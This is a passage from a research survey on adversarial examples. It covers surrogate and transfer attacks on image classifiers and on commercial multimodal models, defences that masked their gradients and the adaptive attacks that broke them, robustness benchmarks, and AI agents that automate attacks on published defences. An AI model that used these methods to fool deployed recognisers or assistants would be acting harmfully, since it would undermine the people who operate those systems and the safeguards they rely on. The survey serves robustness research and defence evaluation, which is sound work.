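Someone who can send images to the target and see its answers can use those answers to train a surrogate instead of relying on a ready-made one. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the target label them and trained a small network on the results. They then altered each digit slightly in the direction that most changed the surrogate's output, and sent the new versions for labelling. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. Using random noise for the new images did not work.

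The first target was a classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service. The surrogate trained on the drawn digits got only 67% of MNIST test digits right, but FGSM examples made on it with ε = 0.3 fooled the target 78.7% of the time. Starting from 150 real MNIST digits instead raised this to 84.2%. A surrogate evidently doesn't have to be accurate as long as its boundaries are close to the target's. With 800 queries to each classifier, the researchers fooled Amazon's on 96.2% of digits and Google's on 88.9%.

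These were easy targets because each service had automatically trained its classifier on MNIST, which the researchers had uploaded themselves. The attack could also change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white.

Other query attacks work on one image at a time, without a surrogate. Score-based attacks use the scores that the target returns, while decision-based attacks use only its final label. The most direct score-based method estimates the gradient by changing each pixel value slightly, one at a time, and measuring how the score changes. For a 224-by-224 colour photo, a single gradient takes more than 150,000 queries. Practical methods need far fewer because they change many values at once, but *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, still allows up to 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. By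 contrast, Papernot and colleagues use their queries to train a surrogate, which can be reused for any number of images.

Transfer is usually the only option, because services may charge for queries, cap them or notice thousands of similar images from one account. Worse for someone seeking privacy, each query gives the service another picture of their face. Many operators, such as police forces, would not let the public query their recogniser at all.

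### Transfer to vision transformers

The early experiments used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many current systems use vision transformers instead, and images altered by simple attacks to fool one design often fail to fool the other. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, I-FGSM examples made on the convolutional ResNet-50, with pixel values changed by at most 16 levels, fooled a standard vision transformer, ViT, on only 7.5% of images. The rate was 11.9% for FGSM and 14.5% for MI-FGSM. It was higher for VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using the average over nearby images (31.9%), and for GRA, another gradient-based method (46.3%). Another transformer, Swin, was easier to fool, at 70.9% for GRA.

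Wang and colleagues also found that some published methods did no better than established baselines when they ran them all under the same conditions. They suspect that some earlier comparisons were unfair, so a new method's reported lead over older ones deserves some caution.

The choice of surrogate also affects how often altered images fool other networks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that examples made on a vision transformer fooled Inception v3 much more often than examples made on Inception v3 fooled the transformer. Transformers were also the better surrogates against two designs that are neither transformers nor conventional convolutional networks. A transformer therefore looks like the better choice against an unknown target if only one surrogate is available.

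### Transfer to commercial multimodal models

*ADVEDM* (2025) presents two attacks on multimodal models, which accept images and text and can describe images in words. The attacks are meant to change how a model interprets chosen objects while leaving the rest of the scene alone. The paper tested them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, with four open image-and-text networks standing in for the targets as surrogates. Success was about 20% lower for one attack and 30% lower for the other than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target.

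By September 2026, targeted transfer to commercial models worked most of the time. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made their examples without querying the commercial models. They used three versions of CLIP, an open network trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. For each of 1,000 photos, they picked an unrelated target picture. The attack moved the photo's embedding towards the embeddings of the target picture and its caption, and away from the embedding of the photo's own caption.

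Several features of the attack keep it from fitting the surrogates too closely:

- It matches embeddings from many of the later layers, because the final layer is not always the one that most resembles other models.
- It randomly switches off parts of the surrogates at each step and crops the images at random.
- It penalises changes that work much better on some surrogates or crops than on others.

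In tests on six commercial models, leaving out the random switching lowered the average success rate from 81.4% to 71.2%.

To measure success, Nie and colleagues had each commercial model describe both the altered photo and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. On ten commercial models the average was 77.1%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method and 36.2% for another earlier method that used the same three surrogates. The success rate depended heavily on the budget:

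| Target | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 67% | 81% |
| Average of six commercial models | 48% | 67% | 81% |

Ten years earlier, Liu and colleagues could get at most 46% of targeted examples to transfer, even with larger changes and more closely related networks. The two measures differ, however, since two descriptions can be similar without naming the same object. Part of the improvement probably comes from the surrogates, because CLIP and the commercial models all learn to connect pictures with language. Nie and colleagues found that the later layers of CLIP and of two open multimodal models represent images in similar ways.

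In a separate test that didn't depend on similarity ratings, six commercial models answered questions about ordinary photos. Their average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1% when Nie and colleagues altered the photos. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. This makes some sense if the error arises when the model encodes the picture, because its reasoning then starts from the wrong content.

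The rates from these tests can't be applied to face recognisers, because the tests concern what a picture shows, and a model that mistakes a dog for a train might still tell two faces apart. The tests do suggest that an altered photo can still fool a model after a commercial product has processed it. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), the researchers uploaded altered pictures to GPT, Gemini and Claude through the ordinary web pages. All three described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The paper presents these as illustrations, so they don't show how often such uploads fool the models.

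## How can anyone tell whether a network is robust?

A successful attack shows that a network is weak, but a failed one may only show that the attack was poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a critic can refute a defence (a method meant to make a network resist adversarial examples) with one successful attack, while the designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

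Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit on how much each image may change. As Carlini and Wagner point out, attacks can give only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may lower the figure. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no change within the limit alters the label. Suppose a network classifies all 100 test images correctly, an attack fools it on 40 of them, and a proof covers 25 of the other 60. The network's accuracy under the best possible attack is between 25% and 60%.

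Proofs of robustness are much harder to get for large networks, and they depend on software that may be faulty. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of testing methods, cites a study that found bugs in three established programs for verifying networks. Most of the evidence about defences therefore comes from attacks, and many of the upper bounds on robustness that attacks gave turned out to be far too high.

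### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test, changes how a network learns. It adds a constant T, called the temperature, to softmax. With zᵢ for the logit of label i, the probability becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … ).

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

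1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Use its output probabilities as new labels for the training images. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Classify new images with the second network at T = 1.

Soft labels were meant to stop the second network from fitting its training images too closely, and so remove the "blind spots" where adversarial examples were thought to lie. In early tests, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

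This was a side effect of the temperature. Training at T = 100 divides every logit by 100 before softmax, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large. On MNIST, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The fourth step removes the division, so softmax receives these larger logits at full size.

For example, suppose an ordinary network gives an image the logits 5, 3 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The distilled network learns to give the same image 500, 300 and 100. At T = 1, its probability for the second class is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero and the first class's probability as exactly 1. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). For the second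 class, that is 0.10 in the ordinary network and zero in the distilled one. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope on its way to the pixels, so every pixel's slope is zero too.

When rounding turns a network's gradients into zeros, an attack that follows them can't move, although the adversarial examples are still there. Researchers call this gradient masking. The same rounding made PGD miss adversarial examples in Croce and Hein's tests.

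The first attack to break defensive distillation was a slightly modified version of JSMA, which alters a few pixels at a time. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T before applying softmax, which turns 500, 300 and 100 back into 5, 3 and 1. They also simplified how the attack chooses pixels. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The comparison favours the attack on distillation because they had adapted it for that purpose, but the results show no benefit from the defence.

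The Carlini-Wagner attack needed no modification because it works on the logits, whose gradients don't vanish. It succeeded on every image under all three distance measures. The table gives the average distance between the original and altered images when the target is a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
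| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". This is fair for MNIST but slightly overstated for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances by about 80%. Even so, the resulting L2 distance of 0.60 changes each color value in the image by less than three brightness levels on average.

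Carlini and Wagner also tested whether the distillation temperature mattered. A higher temperature had seemed to give more protection against JSMA, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With their new L2 attack, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example. JSMA's success rate had therefore fallen because the attack coped badly with large logits.

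FGSM failed against distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. Anyone who tested with FGSM alone would therefore have thought the defence worked, even after correcting for the rounding.

A defence can be tested with adversarial examples made on an undefended network, to see whether they transfer to the defended one. This test doesn't depend on the defended network's gradients, and Carlini and Wagner recommend it for every new defence. Distillation fails it, as described above.

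### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Because labelling adversarial examples correctly was hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded them all. Six were much less effective than reported even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present.

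One of the ten used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the images in a dataset vary along them. Its designers had found that adversarial examples have unusually large weights on the last patterns, along which ordinary images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and looked for the reason. MNIST digits have a border that is nearly always black, and the last patterns consist mostly of border pixels. Typical attacks brighten those pixels slightly.

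So the detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such frame, and their adversarial examples did not differ from ordinary images in this way. Even on MNIST, the attacker could avoid detection by changing only the earlier patterns.

Other detectors were neural networks trained to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. On MNIST, one of them caught 98% of Carlini-Wagner examples made without regard to it. To fool the classifier and the detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". If the detector's output is d, positive for images it would reject, the extra class gets the logit

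(d + 1) × (the largest ordinary logit).

Suppose the ordinary logits are 5, 3 and 1. If d = 0.4, the extra logit is 7, so the merged network labels the image "adversarial". If d = −0.2, the extra logit is 4, so the network picks the first class. Any image that the merged network assigns to an ordinary class has therefore also passed the detector, and the usual attack can search for an image assigned to a chosen class. The attack always succeeded, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

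The attacker doesn't need a copy of the detector. In one test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained their own version of a similar defence on half the data and attacked it. The resulting examples fooled a version trained on the other half 98% of the time.

Detection rates also mean little without the false alarm rate. One CIFAR-10 detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with FGSM or JSMA. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images. They suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

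### Seven defences that hid their gradients

Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking caused by the design of the defence itself. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

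Thermometer encoding is a good example of how this happens. Its designers accepted the argument that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, so they tried to break the linearity. They replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, in which the ones extend further as the value rises, like the liquid in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 doesn't change the code, but raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one. Because the code changes only in jumps, its slope is zero almost everywhere, and ordinary gradient descent can't run.

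The designers knew this and built their own attack for such codes, which they also used for adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the image through the real defence, but when it computes slopes, it replaces each sudden step in the code with a ramp that starts at the same pixel value and rises steadily. The slopes are slightly wrong, but over many iterations they still lead to an adversarial example. The attack works far less well if it also uses the ramp when running the image through the defence, because it then optimises against a different network from the one it has to fool.

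BPDA cut the accuracy from 80% to 30%. In the same comparison, a network with adversarial training but no encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network weaker. The designers had trained the encoded network against their own, weaker attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to zero.

The same trick defeats defences that clean up an image before classifying it, such as JPEG compression or reducing the number of colours. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attack can compute slopes as if the cleaning had changed nothing. The trick may also help someone whose anonymized photo has to stay effective after a website compresses it.

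The other two kinds of obfuscated gradient need different remedies or explanations:

- **Randomness.** One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack covering many random choices "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of the transformation, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Accuracy fell to zero, even when an attack counted only if it fooled the network in ten random trials out of ten.
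- **Very long computations.** PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to redraw each picture before classification. Backpropagation through so many operations gives slopes that shrink to nothing or grow without limit. BPDA avoided the problem and reduced accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

Defense-GAN, which also redraws the image with a generative model, was the one defence that was only partly defeated. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that this model can produce, so perfect redrawing would leave them unchanged. In practice the redrawing is imperfect and altered many of them, and the attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. Its failure on the other 55% is a poor reason to trust the defence, because it resulted from poor optimisation in the redrawing.

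The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

They list five signs that gradients may be misleading an attack:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Some images withstand the attack however large the budget. With no limit on the change, an attacker can always turn one picture into another, so accuracy should reach zero.
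- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

The original tests of thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. Examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%, even though an attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without it.

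These signs aren't conclusive either way. Athalye and colleagues warn that they may not cover every case, and an undefended network can show them too. For example, a larger budget barely raised FGSM's error rate on the ordinary ImageNet classifier described earlier.

### Attacks designed for one defence

After 2018, researchers largely agreed that designers should test their defences with an adaptive attack, one built with full knowledge of the finished defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had mostly attempted such attacks, and still defeated all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

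One of the ten detectors from 2017 shows how a reasonable adaptive attack can fail. It ran each image through the network thirty times, randomly switching off different units each time, a technique called dropout, and rejected the image if the answers varied too much. The idea was that the network would still label a real cat as a cat with some units off, while an adversarial example depends on a fragile combination of units.

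Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and detector as before, but the detector still caught 60% of their examples. A designer who stopped there could truthfully have reported that the defence withstood an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to the detector's score, which is computed from probabilities rather than logits, so no single weight c worked throughout the search.

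Their second attempt did not use the score. They chose several random versions of the network and looked for one change to the image that made all of them give the same wrong label. An image that fools every version also produces consistent answers, so the detector accepts it. This worked 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, large enough for people to begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose fivefold to 1.1, but the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner consider this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break, because it made a white-box attack about as hard as a transfer attack.

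Researchers have been slow to test defences rigorously. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly attribute the slow progress, even on small perturbations, to weak testing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report the same problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

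### The standard test

A defence that needs a custom attack is hard to compare with others, so most papers now also report a fixed test. The tester states a budget, which for CIFAR-10 is usually an L∞ distance of 8/255, and runs AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks by Croce and Hein:

| Attack | What it does |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient of the usual loss and adjusts its own step length |
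| Auto-PGD with a logit loss | Does the same with a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if all the logits grow a hundredfold |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary |
| Square Attack | Changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, using the network's scores but no gradients |

The second attack can overcome the kind of rounding that protected distilled networks. The fourth can succeed when gradients are useless, so running the suite also checks for one of the warning signs.

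An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining the attacks image by image matters, as Athalye and colleagues had argued. If two attacks each fool a network on a different 50 of 100 images, the robust accuracy is zero, but testing with either attack alone would give 50%.

Croce and Hein reran the tests of more than 50 defended networks this way. By Talluri's account, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies the same fixed suite to new networks, which makes scores comparable and keeps designers from choosing a convenient attack. But each score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the suite isn't adapted to each network's defense.

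Talluri's survey collects several cases in which the standard test gives too favourable a picture:

- **Stronger attacks exist.** One attack got better results than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. It addresses a form of gradient masking in which one part of the loss drowns out another. Scionis and colleagues' combinations of attacks, described earlier, also beat AutoAttack for L2.
- **Popular training methods can mask gradients.** TRADES, a form of adversarial training that weighs ordinary accuracy against resistance to attack, does this with some choices of batch size and learning rate.
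- **Randomised defences need more care.** Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then has a generative model remove it step by step, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. Earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and often only one random trial. With correct gradients and enough trials, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.
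- **A single distance covers only one kind of change.** A comparison of 16 networks under nine attacks at twenty strengths found that, for the worst attack on each, accuracy was below random guessing.

The last result is less alarming than it sounds, because any network fails if the budget is large enough, and a worst-case figure depends heavily on the strongest attack tested. The average is misleading too, because an attacker can choose the most damaging kind of change. In Talluri's own tests on CIFAR-10, networks that did well on average over several kinds of change did 23.5 percentage points worse against the most damaging kind. Talluri is the survey's only author and draws on nine sources, so the survey is a better guide to what the problems are than to how common they are.

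Faster checks can't replace attacks, but they may help testers decide which networks to attack. One such check, the robustness diagnostic index, measures how well a network separates the classes internally and takes about a thirtieth of the time of an ordinary PGD test. Talluri reports that it ranks networks much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81, which means the two agree on the order of about nine pairs of networks in ten. Its inventors tested it only on convolutional networks, and a ranking doesn't show how robust any of the networks are.

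Good reporting matters as much as the choice of attack. Athalye and colleagues ask for specific claims that others can test, such as 90% accuracy within a stated L∞ budget against an attacker with full access. They reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that slows an attack from one second to ten hasn't made the network more robust. Like Carlini and Wagner, they also ask designers to release their code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors from their descriptions because the designers hadn't released the code.

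### Can AI agents do the testing?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and there are far more defences than experts willing to test them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language models could do this work. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated software. The researchers got defences from 46 papers working, in 51 versions, and added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to follow.

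An AI agent gets the code of a defence, 1,000 images and the usual limit on pixel changes (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST), and has to return altered images. The attack succeeds if the network's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This is easy to check automatically because nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

The researchers' agent works in four stages, much as a person would. It gets the defended network to run, makes it possible to compute gradients through it, tries FGSM to check whether the gradients are useful, and finally runs an iterative attack. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

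Most of the failures happened before any attack began. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that it doesn't have. The later failures look more like those of human testers. In one case, the agent replaced an operation that had no gradient with one that just returned the sum of the pixels. The program ran, but it gave the attack no useful direction to follow. The agent also never found the right remedy for obfuscated gradients that it could compute but not usefully follow.

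Scores rose during 2025. The last two rows come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published that summer at ICML, a machine learning conference.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success against real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

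Many of the 63% of published defences that survived did so because the agent couldn't operate their code, so the table doesn't show that they are all sound. Breaking 100% of the defences may be impossible, since the collection includes some adversarially trained networks that could keep more than half of their accuracy under any attack now known. Carlini and colleagues add that breaking one of their versions doesn't conclusively refute the defence, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. Some of the defences also have published attacks that could have been in a model's training data, but giving an agent the attack paper made little difference, at least with the early 2025 models.

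An agent's attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version, so a designer could afford to run one before publishing. The designer would learn something useful if the attack succeeded, though a failure would prove little.

The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, so current agents would probably score higher. In a related test on language models, *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of existing white-box attacks to improve on, and the algorithms they produced outperformed all of the more than thirty existing methods. This casts some doubt on the 2020 judgement that adaptive attacks need a human expert. But better attacks don't by themselves produce better defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) still found no defence that was scalable, provable and robust in practice for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

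## Can a network be trained to resist, and what does it cost?

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, and the only two they failed to refute were forms of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against its current weights. The operator of a face recogniser can train it on altered faces in the same way, so the limits of adversarial training matter for privacy as well as security.

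### Training on single steps

Unlike L-BFGS, FGSM is quick enough to make new adversarial examples at every training step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ · loss(x, y) + ½ · loss(x + ε · sign(∇loss(x, y)), y).

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. When the network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

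Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped. Randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel left the error rate on FGSM examples at 86.2%, and noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. Random noise seldom makes a digit much harder to classify, so training on it does little to prepare the network for changes chosen to cause errors.

For a linear classifier, the effect of adversarial training is easy to calculate. FGSM lowered the four-pixel classifier's score by 1.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it would lower the score of any image by the same amount if no pixels were clipped. Training on the worst case is therefore the same as ordinary training with ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) subtracted from the score for the correct answer. This favours small weights, much as a penalty on that sum would. Unlike a penalty, which applies however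 well the classifier is doing, the subtraction has little effect once the margin is wide. An image with a score of 10 would still score 8.4 after the attack, so its training loss would stay close to zero.

### Why one step is not enough

The adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples made using its own gradients and 19.6% of those made using the ordinary network's. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a sign of misleading gradients. The difference here is small, but later work found much clearer cases of the same problem.

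Single-step training measures the loss only at the point FGSM reaches. A network can lower the loss there by becoming less sensitive to perturbations throughout the budget, or by curving the loss so that FGSM steps past its peak. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by 40δ − 200δ². With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves the pixel by 0.2, where the two terms cancel, so training has no increase in loss to correct. But at δ = 0.1, the loss is 2 higher than for the original image, enough to lower the probability of the correct label from 90% to 12%. PGD reaches that point because it takes smaller steps. This fits the sharp curvature that Tramèr and colleagues measured in networks trained on one-step attacks.

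Researchers call a sudden collapse of this kind during training "catastrophic overfitting". *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed about half the time on CIFAR-10. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Four runs is a small sample, since a method that collapses half the time would still get through four runs about one time in sixteen. Only a multi-step method did better in the same comparison, and it needed several times as much computation.

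### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues made the worst case within the budget the explicit goal of training. With θ for the network's weights, the problem is

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the trainer's. In practice, the two alternate:

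1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on each, using the current weights.
2. Compute the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images.
3. Move the weights slightly against those slopes.
4. Start again with the next batch and new attacks, because the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, if only one perturbation δ maximises the loss, a tiny change in the weights affects the worst-case loss exactly as it affects the loss at δ. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem justifies the step only approximately.

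Most of the extra compute goes to the inner search. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### How robust are the best networks?

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the best network that RobustBench listed in April 2026 classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack. On the same list, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.14% and 44.04%, and an ordinary network scored 94.78% and 0%. A competitor called MeanSparse reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a version of Auto-PGD reduced this to 73.10% by using BPDA, which approximates gradients for operations that are hard to differentiate.

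Much of the progress came from extra training images, most of them synthetic. These entries all use the same large network design, WideResNet-70-16:

| Extra training images | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better image generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

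The training recipes also differed, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. Robust accuracy also rose with network size. With the same 100 million synthetic images, it was 58.50% for a small network, 63.38% for a larger one and 66.10% for the largest.

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the current leader on 300 million synthetic images, tried to predict how far this could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss with a formula that, for synthetic images as good as real ones, is

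loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. The fit implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The largest training run in the study used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction assumes the fit still holds at hundreds of millions of times more computation than was tested.

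Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether people would do better than 90%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy would be 90.46%, assuming that people would label all the other images correctly. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and that 39% of those clearly showed something else. By the usual definition, the 727 images are not adversarial examples, since a person's answer changes too. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

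The two 90% figures may match so closely partly by chance, because the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted. Still, a budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some of these tiny images show.

On ImageNet, the usual L∞ budget is half as large, at 4/255. In May 2026, the best network listed in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) had 78.62% ordinary accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 71.0% robust accuracy for a network that was not on that list. That network has a billion weights and was trained on more than a billion images. The paper's code repository gives its ordinary accuracy as 83.9%.

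Training on this scale was practical because most of it used small images and two-step attacks, with larger images and three-step attacks only for a short period at the end. In a trial on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut the computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points. Using one-step attacks instead of three-step ones did not reduce robust accuracy in the first stage, but reduced it by 1.9 points in the final stage.

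### What happens to ordinary accuracy?

Papers on robust networks rarely report how an ordinary network performs on the same images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) made that comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images they lost on average. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Compared with an ordinary network of the same or similar design | Compared with the best ordinary network |
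|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

The last column overstates the loss from adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and sometimes far more training data. The middle column is fairer but rough, because for 94 networks Bunzel had no published figure for the same design and used one for a related design. Counting only exact matches lowers the loss on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 points to 14.0 and changes the other rows by half a point or less. The middle column may also understate the loss where a robust network had extra training images and its ordinary counterpart did not.

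According to the theory of non-robust features, the loss occurs because a network that must withstand changes to a faint but useful texture has to give up the information in that texture. Not everyone accepts that the loss is unavoidable, and it has shrunk. The robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.56% ordinary accuracy, compared with 77.35% for those from 2024. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one also helps. MixedNUTS does this and has 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so unlisted networks may do better.

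### Do robust networks judge images as people do?

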